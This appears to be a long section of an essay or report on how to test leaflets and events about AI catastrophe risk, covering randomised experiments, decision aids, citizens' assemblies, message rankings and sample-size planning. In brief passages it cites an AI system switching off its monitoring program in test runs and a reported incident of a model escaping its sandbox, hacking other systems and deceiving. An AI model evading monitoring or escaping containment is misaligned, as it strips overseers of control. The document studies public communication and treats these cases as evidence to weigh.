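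### Equivalent wordings and changed facts

A communicator can also test decisions without asking people about their knowledge or feelings, by describing the same policy in two equivalent ways and seeing whether support changes. Half the readers, chosen at random, read that a law would remove 30% of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and the other half read that it would leave 70% of the risk in place. The two groups should support the law equally, and a good leaflet should shrink any gap between them. If support is 15 points higher in the first group, many people are reacting to the wording, as they did when researchers described one vaccine in two ways.

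A second test changes a material fact and checks whether readers notice. In the earlier example, a citizen supported a safety law when it would remove 30% of the risk but not when it would remove only 5%. A communicator could assign people at random to read the leaflet or not, and then ask everyone about one of two versions of the law. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Support if the law removes 30% of the risk | Support if it removes 5% | Difference |
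|---|---|---|---|
| No leaflet | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| Leaflet | 72% | 51% | 21 points |

The leaflet improved its readers' decisions, because they distinguished a useful law from a nearly useless one, which people who had not read it hardly did. But average support across the two versions of the law was 61.5% among readers, compared with 69% among non-readers, so the second evaluator, who wanted more people to back the law, would call the leaflet a failure.

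This test works for groups but can't identify which individuals decided badly, because a reader may have good reasons to support even the weak law or to oppose both versions. The communicator can ask a few people in each group to explain their choice, which will show whether they missed the number or had a reason to ignore it.

### Trials of patient decision aids

Medicine has the best evidence that such tools can inform people. A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a decision, explains the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out what matters to them. The latest review by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles health research, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It covers 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants and 71 decisions, most often about heart treatment and cancer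 screening.

*The Meaning of Screening*, a study of an educational game for prenatal screening, summarises the main results of a review of decision aids. The aids raised knowledge by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. People who used them were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, so if 30% of a control group understood the risks accurately, about 58% of the aid's users would. People were also more likely to choose in line with their values when the aid included exercises to clarify those values. The reviewers found no evidence that decision aids increased anxiety or regret.

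These results are encouraging, though the comparison was often easy. Cochrane's *decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions* explains that the control groups received usual care, which may have meant general information or nothing at all. Many teams also reported their methods badly. In 161 of the trials, the reviewers mostly could not tell whether the teams had kept patients and staff from knowing who received the decision aid. How well a decision aid for AI works might also depend on its format, since *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes inconsistent effects across brochures, websites and telephone calls for cancer patients.

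Decision aids can inform people without pushing them towards one option. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, a review of reviews, found that they more than tripled the odds of good knowledge about cancer risks and screening (odds ratio 3.36). They had no clear effect on screening attendance, which may have fallen somewhat or risen slightly (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.13). The individual studies varied a lot, and some people could have decided to go while others decided not to, leaving the average little changed.

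Only some of this applies to AI. A patient has an appointment, a doctor to question and a strong reason to pay attention, while a voter with a leaflet about an AI treaty has none of these. A gain of 12 points among patients therefore doesn't mean that voters would learn as much. The knowledge test is easy to adapt, though, because people can misunderstand a treaty just as they can an operation.

The test for a values-consistent choice needs more work. A woman's attitude to screening is separate from whether she goes, so researchers can compare the two. For a treaty, a reader's attitude and her choice are nearly the same thing, because supporting it is usually all she can do, so almost everyone would pass. The researcher has to ask about the values behind the choice, for example how long a delay to new medical treatments the reader would accept to halve a 5% risk of extinction. If she would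 accept one year, believes the treaty would cause a ten-year delay, and supports it anyway, her answers seem to conflict. She may have missed a fact, or she may have another reason, such as wanting AI companies to have less power. The researcher can ask a follow-up question to find out which.

Accurate risk perception is the hardest outcome to apply from medical research to AI risk communication. Medical researchers can compare a patient's estimate with what happened to thousands of earlier patients, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe.

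### Writing an answer key when experts disagree

Scoring readers' own estimates of the risk against the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would treat an opinion as a measurement and reward readers for deferring to it. A reader can understand the survey and disagree with the median. She may know that the median researcher said 5% but think the risk is 40% because she doubts that companies will take precautions, or 0.1% because she expects people to switch off any system that misbehaves.

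The remedy is to split the question in two. "What did the typical researcher in the survey say?" has a right answer, and the communicator can score it. "What do you think the chance is?" has no known right answer, so she should record the reply without scoring it. Several other kinds of question have answers that worried and sceptical experts can agree on:

- What a claim means. Readers should know whether "catastrophe" in a survey means extinction or a financial loss, and whether an estimate assumes that governments do nothing.
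- Who disagrees, and why. Readers should be able to give the main arguments on each side, whether or not they accept them.
- What a policy would do. The text of a treaty or bill settles whom it covers, what it bans and who enforces it. Its effect on the risk is a forecast, and experts may disagree about that too.

The communicator can also check whether a reader's estimates contradict each other. For example, the chance of extinction by 2030 can't be higher than the chance by 2100. But estimates that pass this check can still be very inaccurate.

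Waiting won't reveal the right probability either. If somebody gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and nothing happens, the forecast may have been good or far too high. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to score the forecast. Forecasters can show their skill on questions that will resolve sooner, such as how much money Americans will lose to cybercrime by 2031. Doing well on those questions is a reason to take a forecaster a little more seriously, but it doesn't show that she can forecast extinction.

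People on both sides should help write the answer key. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin consider it ethically imperative that experts with opposing views contribute when a topic is contested and involves values. They also advise confidentiality, so that experts can say things their colleagues might dislike. For the AI leaflet, a worried researcher and a sceptical one could each mark the draft key without seeing the other's marks. The communicator would then keep the items they agree on and rewrite the rest to ask about the reasons for each view. For example, "Would an advanced AI resist being switched off?" would become "Why do some researchers think it would, and why do others think it wouldn't?" Each researcher could then judge whether a reader has stated that researcher's side fairly.

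In a test of understanding, the choice of questions matters as well as the answers. A test with eight questions about how AI might kill people and none about the drawbacks of a treaty would give top marks to readers of a one-sided leaflet, so it needs questions about both.

### Six items for the AI leaflet

These sample items test recall, explanation and inference. They are written for a leaflet that describes the 2023 survey, the main arguments about losing control of AI, and a safety law that applies only to companies based in the country.

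| Item | Answer that earns full marks |
|---|---|
| 1. In the 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at or below what figure? (1%, 5%, 16% or 50%) | 5% |
| 2. Maria believes that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. She also thinks human extinction is unlikely. Can she consistently believe both? Explain. | Yes, if she thinks that nobody is likely to build it |
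| 3. In your own words, how might people lose control of an AI system that nobody designed to be harmful? | The system pursues something its developers did not intend, and they fail to notice this or are unable to stop it |
| 4. Give one reason why an expert might be very worried about this, and one reason why another expert might not be. | A reason that each side would accept as its own, such as that AI may act to preserve itself, and that AI is a tool people can switch off |
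| 5. A company moves its offices and computers to a country without the safety law. Does it still have to pass the tests? How does this affect the case for the law? | No, and the law would remove less of the risk if many companies did the same |
| 6. In 6 of 200 test runs, an AI system switched off a program that was monitoring it. Does this show that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 3%? | No, it shows how often this system did this in this test |

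The wrong options in the first item are chosen to reveal specific mistakes. A reader who picks 16% has confused the mean with the median, and one who picks 50% may have mixed up the share of researchers with the size of the risk. If many people make the same mistake, the writer knows which sentence to fix. Supporters and opponents of the law should give the same answer to the fifth item. If supporters do much worse, they may be resisting an unwelcome fact, or the fact may be hidden in a footnote.

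The communicator can ask for a confidence rating on the first and last items and on the yes-or-no parts of the second and fifth. She should put the question that asks for the reader's own estimate on a separate page, so that readers don't think it has a correct answer.

### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on AI

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies offer a rough test of considered judgment because they show what people think after hours or days of learning and discussion, rather than the few minutes they give a leaflet. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. Researchers often compare participants with a control group that did not take part. A citizens' assembly usually has fewer people, lasts longer and writes recommendations.

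Several deliberative polls on AI took place in 2025, though they dealt with more ordinary matters than catastrophe. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The control groups can help separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of that month's news.

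In November 2025, the same laboratory brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. In discussion, they were open to these riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports much the same findings. Neither gives knowledge scores, so a reader can't tell whether people changed their minds because they understood agents better.

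A simpler method leaves out the discussion. In summer 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults briefings and arguments for and against several AI policies, after experts on each side had reviewed the material. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 79% wanted a government test for AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives. Another proposal, similar to the treaty in the AI leaflet, was an internationally enforced ban on weapons that use AI to fire without human control. Most people found the arguments against this treaty convincing (60–64%), but more found the arguments for it convincing (74–81%), and 74% supported it, down from 81% in 2024. Respondents came from opt-in panels like YouGov's, but the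 pattern suggests that people can take opposing arguments seriously and still reach a clear view.

### Whether the briefing steers the outcome

The main objection to these exercises is that whoever writes the briefing can steer the result. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes an example from the Swiss university EPFL. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 were willing to attend. The organisers chose 40 of the 177 by weighted lottery. Over four days in November 2025, the participants heard from experts and politicians and wrote 20 proposals. In an exit survey, they reported a more favourable view of AI on average than before.

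EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* names Marcel Salathé as the centre's co-director. He gave the factual introduction on the first day, which covered Swiss AI initiatives, and spoke again on the second. One of the final proposals asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. The citizens may have had good reasons for this, and people in the survey already trusted universities more than any other institution. But a campaigner would face hard questions if she organised an assembly and gave its opening talk, and it then recommended funding her own group.

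Participants rated the neutrality of the EPFL team at 9.8 out of 11. This is reassuring about how the team behaved, but people can't notice when a fact they have never heard is left out. Their ratings therefore have the same weakness as self-rated understanding. The report includes no test of what participants learned, so their shift towards a more favourable view could reflect better knowledge, the host's friendliness or the pleasure of spending four days with people who work on AI.

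Earlier deliberations also made people more positive about AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported on a forum about AI chatbots with 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls in four countries, after which more participants saw AI positively. The control group makes the forum better evidence that the event changed opinions, but it can't show that a different briefing would have had the same effect. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a poll about the use of AI in parole, welfare-to-work programmes and refugee placement, in which people became more supportive after learning about the specific uses. However, people's reactions to learning about a parole system don't show how they would react to the arguments about extinction.

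*Beyond Polarization* (2026) offers some evidence that people respond to reasons in these discussions. Statements of support for a position predicted later shifts in a group's opinion, and they were better predictors when speakers justified them well. The novelty of an argument did not improve the prediction. This is a correlation, however, and a well-justified argument can still rest on a slanted briefing.

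An organiser could test whether a briefing steers participants by using two versions. Worried experts would draft one and sceptics the other, and each side would correct the other's draft. The organiser would then assign the briefings to groups at random. If both sets of groups ended up with similar views, who drafted the briefing probably mattered little. If they didn't, the organiser should publish both results and not claim to have found the public's considered judgment. Testing participants' knowledge before and after would show whether one briefing taught them more.

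Demand for such an exercise on the greatest dangers is growing. In September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore called for a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, on how fast frontier AI should advance (Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*). Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are good at judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but poor at diagnosing technical incidents. The same division makes sense for AI catastrophe. Forty citizens can say what they would give up to make extinction less likely, and their answer deserves weight because it is about their own values. But four days of briefings won't qualify them to settle whether the risk is 1% or 20%, which specialists still haven't settled after years of trying.

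### Comprehension and the Harvard event

People testing a talk or leaflet about AI catastrophe could easily use most of these measures, but they may choose to ask about something else. Kestin and Soares asked people before and after the Harvard event how likely a catastrophe was, how confident they were in that estimate, and how high a priority the issue should have. These questions are useful for finding out whether an event raised concern, but they don't measure comprehension, calibration or informed choice because none of them has an agreed right answer.

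The attendees became more confident in their estimates. This may have been because they learned how the arguments work, or because the speaker was persuasive. Three more questions on each form could have helped to separate these explanations: what is the main argument that AI will escape human control, what is the best objection to it, and what would an international halt stop?

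## Testing concern and support for policy

The second evaluator, who judges the AI leaflet by whether readers worry more or back a treaty, can write his questionnaire in an afternoon, because nobody has to agree on the right answer to "How worried are you?" Showing that the leaflet caused any change is harder. People who test messages about AI mostly use randomised survey experiments, before-and-after surveys, forced-choice rankings or dial tests, which are suited to different questions.

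### Randomised survey experiments

A randomised survey experiment has the same design as a randomised trial of understanding, but the questions are about people's opinions. The difference in answers between people who read a message and the control group estimates the message's effect.

*Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the communications consultancy Teneo, tested ways to win support for AI in Britain. In early 2026, Teneo randomly assigned 2,004 adults to six groups. Five groups each read a different argument for AI, about 150 words long, and the sixth read nothing. Teneo then asked all the participants whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the UK.

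| Message | Supported increasing use of AI | Found the message believable | Found it relevant to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 45% | | |
| AI will improve public services | 56% | 64% | 56% |
| AI will make everyday life easier | 52% | 57% | 47% |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 48% | 56% | 42% |
| AI can make everyone better off | 46% | 43% | 36% |
| AI can be safe and responsible | 45% | 63% | 60% |

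More readers found the safety message relevant than any other message, and nearly two-thirds believed it, but people who read it supported AI no more than the control group did. If Teneo had only asked people to rate the messages, it might have recommended one with no detectable effect on support.

Teneo's conclusion that only one argument really changed minds is a little too strong. With about 330 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is nearly 8 percentage points. The public-services message's 11-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points. The everyday-life message had a 7-point lead, just within the margin of error, so it may have worked too. Chance usually inflates the top result when several messages are tested, so a repeat would probably find a smaller effect for the public-services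 message.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a claim disputed among people who worry about AI: that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In 2024, after preregistering their hypotheses and planned analyses, they ran three randomised experiments with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about existential risks, another read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the manner of the *New York Times*.

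Reading about existential risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing such disasters, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Concern about present harms did not reliably fall. In the second experiment, headlines about existential risks seemed to lower the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. People still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

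Judging by these experiments, campaigners who warn readers about extinction probably won't make them care much less about bias or misinformation. But critics also fear that newspapers, funders and governments will neglect present harms, and a survey of individual readers can't test that. The effect on beliefs about existential risk was modest, at 0.28 points, or 7% of the scale's range.

In an earlier American experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues did ask about policy, measuring opinions on developing, funding and banning AI. People who read about AI as a form of social progress supported AI more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference by themselves. Comparing the two texts can't show whether the first raised support or the second lowered it, so a campaigner also needs to know what people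 who have read neither think.

### Before-and-after surveys

In a before-and-after survey, people answer the same questions before and after receiving a message. This method is cheap and suits public lectures, where few people would want to be in a control group. *Paper Summary* describes an early before-and-after study that tested messages about human extinction from AI on Americans and Dutch people.

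At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his arguments and raising objections, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the answers that 89 of them gave before and after the event. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

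The median's 20-point rise, from 50% to 70%, makes the event look more persuasive than it was. The form offered seven bands instead of asking for an exact number, and those two figures are the midpoints of neighbouring bands, so the median could only move in large steps. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The share who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%.

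People who knew little about the subject moved the most:

| How much they had heard of the arguments before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers may have changed their views because they were hearing good arguments for the first time, or because people without settled views tend to shift them towards those of whoever is speaking. A talk by an equally able sceptic would have helped tell these explanations apart. The fall among experts came from only two people. Participants also reported their prior knowledge only after the event, when those who had found the arguments surprising may have remembered knowing less than they actually had.

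Kestin and Soares calculated that their results were 3,734 times more likely if people were more inclined to move up than down than if both directions were equally likely. This makes luck a poor explanation, but it doesn't rule out social pressure, which the paper acknowledges. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the study, so both had a stake in the event going well. Another 40 people filled in only the first form. If some of them left early because they were unconvinced, the 89 who filled in both forms would look more persuaded than the whole audience. The form did not ask about the international halt that Soares wants, so the survey can't show whether the talk increased support for it.

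In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether readers' views change when a text describes AI in human terms, for example by saying that it "thinks". Among 718 readers, this wording made little or no difference. To check that one reading session could change anyone's views at all, the team ran a before-and-after test with another 97 people, who read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI.

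After reading the packet, people took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a change than no change, was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. A factor of 1 would favour neither. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more afraid of humans losing control of AI, so a campaigner who used this packet could be fairly sure of making people think worse of AI, but not of convincing them of that particular danger.

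The result for safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. To avoid repetition, the team asked one set of questions about testing before the packet and a different set afterwards, and every participant got the two sets in the same order. If people tend to answer the second set more pessimistically, confidence would have seemed to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The 718 people who read other packets answered the same two sets and could have served as a rough control group, but the team's test of the Doomsday packet included only that packet's readers. The team used a reading quiz only to exclude people who had not read carefully, and did not ask about support for particular policies.

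A test without a control group can overstate a leaflet's effect. Suppose 40% of the AI leaflet's readers support a treaty before they read it, and 52% support it two weeks later. Over the same two weeks, support in a control group rises from 40% to 47% because an AI accident is in the news. The leaflet's effect is then 12 − 7 = 5 points, less than half of the rise among its readers. In September 2026, YouGov reported that Americans' concerns about AI were rising quickly, so a campaign running a test that autumn without a control group could easily have mistaken that rise for its own effect.

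### Forced-choice ranking

Trippenbach and colleagues based their advice to talk about jobs and children partly on a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans four of these messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person answered 15 of these questions and so saw each message three or four times, in different combinations.

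A simple score for a message is the number of times people chose it as most compelling, minus the number of times they chose it as least compelling, divided by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 3,000 times, with 1,050 "most" choices and 450 "least" choices, would score (1,050 − 450) ÷ 3,000 = 0.2. If everyone chose at random, every message would score about zero. Making people choose is useful because people who rate messages one by one often give nearly all of them high marks.

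The six themes were jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Jobs had the highest average score, and the theme of children also scored very well. Existential risk had the lowest average and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

With only three messages on each theme, one message that performs badly can significantly lower the average. This happened with the mental health theme, where one message described an AI that had been a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been zero instead of negative. The existential messages might also have done better with different wording, and the paper acknowledges that it tested only a few of the possible messages.

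Although existential risk ranked low, messages about another catastrophic AI risk, weapons of mass destruction, did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A campaigner who worries about both dangers could therefore lead with weapons rather than jobs.

A bigger limitation is that a ranking doesn't measure persuasion. MaxDiff scores only compare the 18 messages with one another, so they don't show how many people any message would persuade, whether it ranks first or last. People may also choose a message about jobs because they already agreed with it. In the British test, the safety message was popular but did not raise support for AI, and a popular message about jobs could fail in the same way. Headlines about existential risk, the theme that came last in this ranking, did change beliefs in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

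Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. But they did not measure whether anyone acted, ask for views on AI policy before and after reading the messages, or use a control group. They explained the ranking partly by suggesting that people avoid reminders of their own death, but they had no direct evidence for their explanation and recommended controlled studies to test it. MaxDiff is still a good way to narrow 18 drafts to two or three before a randomised experiment.

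### Dial tests

In a dial test, people turn a dial or move a slider while they listen to a script, so the organisers can see which passages listeners like as they hear them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The scripts began with current problems such as job losses and harm to children, then turned to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals for regulation, including government tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

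In the first round, people supported the proposals whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. If this is true of Americans generally, a campaign for safety tests may not need to make anyone afraid of extinction, and a rise in fear would be poor evidence that the campaign was gaining support. Similarly, in the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% favoured independent safety standards and 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, so at least 13% favoured the standards without sharing that concern. A treaty to limit the most powerful systems may be different, because people would have to give up more.

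The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In Engagious's summary, an OpenAI model had escaped from its "sandbox" (a closed test environment), hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed catastrophic risks as fearmongering.

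A real event plausibly persuades people who distrust company leaders, but the two rounds differed in other ways. The second script included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it described AI as dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. To isolate the effect of the incident, Engagious would have needed to assign people at random to two otherwise identical scripts. Its summary omits the dial scores and the number of participants. It also doesn't report whether people understood how little a single incident can show about the chance of a catastrophe, so their horror may have been out of proportion to the evidence.

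Dial tests and focus groups are more useful for finding where an argument loses support. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. A writer of the AI leaflet could use these findings to decide which objection to answer first, then test the new version on a larger sample.

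### From opinions to actions

People who say they would sign a petition may not do it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people actually signed. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. The chatbot argued for a real petition with some participants, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, and discussed a non-political topic with a control group. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

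The approaches that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, which may explain the difference.

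These experiments were not about AI risk, and the comparison covered only 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and eight in the second. With so few versions, the comparison could have missed even a moderately strong link between opinions and signatures. Signing a petition is also easier than attending a meeting or changing one's vote. But a campaign that needs signatures should count them, because the message that changes the most opinions may not be the one that gets existing supporters to act.

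In their experiments on AI risk messages, Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development. In the second experiment, they also asked about support for AI policies. They report neither result in the main text of their article, so a campaigner can't learn from it whether the existential headlines increased support for regulation.

### Pressure, ceilings and fading effects

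Participants can often guess what a researcher hopes to find, and some will answer accordingly. Someone who has just heard Soares speak for his cause may feel that a lower estimate would be rude, even on an anonymous form. A control group that reads nothing doesn't solve this problem, because its members have no message that would help them guess the researcher's aim. Giving the control group a different message about the same policy helps. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *The As-If Machine*, which tested a program that helps people write stories about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. One control group read an expert's story on the same issue, and another used the program to write about something unrelated.

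Their results also suggest that a feeling is a poor stand-in for policy support. Compared with the expert's story, the program made the danger feel closer by almost the same amount for cuts to science funding and for cyberattacks on satellites, but it increased policy support more than three times as much for satellites as for science funding. A leaflet that makes AI catastrophe feel real could likewise add a lot of support for one policy and hardly any for another.

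A survey question hits a ceiling when too few people are left to persuade. Before the Harvard event, 93% of the matched attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% did, a net gain of two people. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%, or by about eleven people, so a question with only "agree" and "disagree" as answers would have missed most of the change. A scale from 0 to 100 leaves even more room to show a change. A campaign whose policy already has 86% support should ask about something harder, such as whether people would accept higher prices or slower medical progress in return for the policy.

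Support can also return to its earlier level after people see a message. None of the AI studies described here reports surveying the same people again weeks later. Legislators may take years to ratify a treaty, so an increase in support that fades within days matters little unless people have already acted, for example by writing to their representative.

### The same yardstick applied to AI's benefits

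A message could overcome all of these problems and still be false, because attitude change is measured by how many people changed their views, not by whether they had good reason to. Companies can use the same measure to test messages meant to make people less worried. FGS Global's *Radar Pulse*, which describes 2026 research meant to help companies influence the debate about AI, reports a survey of 7,052 people in seven countries. After seeing some of AI's practical benefits, 37% said they had a more positive view of it. The figure was 46% in the United States and 44% in Germany.

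Wilson, who wants more public concern about AI, got a similar result in the opposite direction. After people in his pilot study read a roughly three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation of AI.

Both figures give the share of people who moved in the desired direction, not the difference from a control group, and leave out anyone who moved the other way. If 37% of people became more positive about AI and 30% became more negative, the message would have had little overall effect. Even perfect versions of these studies could not show whether readers should be more hopeful or more afraid. Both messages might be accurate, since AI could shorten hospital waiting lists and still escape human control, or either might be exaggerated.

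Suppose a campaign tests two sentences for the AI leaflet. The first, "Half of AI researchers expect AI to wipe us out," is false and raises support for a treaty by 9 points. The second, "Nearly half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently powerless," is a fair summary of the 2023 survey and raises support by 5 points. If the campaign chooses by score alone, it will print the false sentence. The more drafts it tests, the more likely it is that an exaggerated one will score highest, so the campaign should check every draft for accuracy before testing any of them.

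### The advocate's reply

A campaigner could accept all of this and still insist on measuring support. She is openly campaigning for a treaty rather than trying to educate people, so her leaflet has failed if readers can explain the treaty perfectly but don't care whether it passes. Politicians look at what voters want and how much they want it, not at how well they understand the treaty. She would also be foolish not to measure opinion when her opponents do.

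She is right that her campaign needs a measure of support, and that a test of understanding can't replace it. Checking her facts separately also answers much of the complaint about truth. But if support is the outcome that matters, she should be dissatisfied with most of the existing evidence. The American ranking measured which themes people find compelling, and the Harvard survey measured how likely an audience thinks extinction is, but neither shows whether a message would win votes for a treaty.

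### A sound test of a campaign leaflet

Her own test could begin with several drafts of the leaflet. A worried expert and a sceptical one would each mark factual errors and misleading omissions, and she would correct or drop the drafts with problems. She could then use a MaxDiff exercise to narrow the remaining drafts to two. Next, she would randomly assign people to read one of these or a leaflet of similar length on another subject, such as home insulation. She could also compare a vivid story with a plain factual version to see whether the story was worth the trouble. In a climate experiment with 1,654 people, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that personalised stories did no better than a factual report at winning support for policies or donations.

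Before collecting any answers, she should register one main outcome, such as the share of people who support the treaty after reading a short description of what it would do and cost. Otherwise she could ask twenty questions and publicise whichever one moved. She also needs enough people. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the share who support the policy without the leaflet and d is the smallest effect worth detecting. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If 30% support the treaty to begin with and she wants to detect a rise of 5 points, she needs 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.05², or about 1,340 people in each group. Groups of 330, like those in the British test, can reliably detect only effects of about 10 points or more, which is a lot to expect from one leaflet.

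She should offer everyone, including the control group, a real chance to write to their representative, and count the messages they send. A month later, the same people could answer questions about the treaty and rank AI among other problems in a general survey on political issues. If the treaty questions appeared alongside others on housing and schools, fewer people would connect them with the leaflet and try to please her. The ranking would also show whether the leaflet had raised AI's salience.

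Voters will also hear from the other side, so half of each group could read the best case against the treaty before answering the follow-up survey. If the leaflet's effect disappears in that half, the leaflet mainly persuaded people who didn't know the objections. A leaflet that mentions the treaty's drawbacks may keep more of its effect, which would give the campaigner a practical reason to include them.

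The campaigner should report losses of support for the treaty as well as gains. Because American liberals and conservatives increasingly disagree about AI, a leaflet might raise support by 6 points in one group and lower it by 6 in the other, leaving the average unchanged while making the treaty a partisan cause. The campaigner should plan to compare the two groups in advance and recruit enough people from each to do so.

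A group that can't afford thousands of participants can still randomise on a small scale. At a public talk, the organisers could give a questionnaire to a randomly chosen half of the audience on the way in and to the other half on the way out, then compare the answers. Each person would answer only once, so nobody could raise their answer the second time to show that they had been listening. People could still feel pressure to please the speaker, and the organisers would have to keep track of anyone who left early.

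## Interpreting mixed results and reporting what a message achieved

A leaflet tested for both understanding and support may improve one but not the other. Readers can learn a lot without changing their minds, or trust a text more and agree with it less. In experiments on vaccines, nuclear power and climate change that measured several outcomes, the message that did best on one outcome often did no better, or did worse, on another.

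### Trust and support

Communicators often worry that audiences will trust them less if they are honest about drawbacks. To test this, Kerr and colleagues took persuasive texts based on official material and rewrote them to follow the five rules for evidence communication. They then compared the persuasive and balanced versions in two randomised experiments in Britain.

The first took place in April 2021, with adults under 50 who had not yet received a COVID-19 vaccine. The persuasive text came from the National Health Service website and described the vaccines as safe and effective. The balanced text presented vaccination as the reader's choice, gave results from a typical trial, listed how often common side effects occurred, and stated that nobody knew how long immunity would last.

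In the second experiment, 1,034 adults read about building a new nuclear power station. The persuasive text drew on government policy papers and cited reliable low-carbon electricity and 10,000 construction jobs as benefits. The balanced text added that nuclear power cost more per unit than renewables, that storing its waste was a long-term challenge, and that the jobs figure was a low-quality estimate.

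| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Persuasive text | Balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines: trust in the information | 5.28 | 5.39 |
| Vaccines: trust in the people who produced it | 5.16 | 5.28 |
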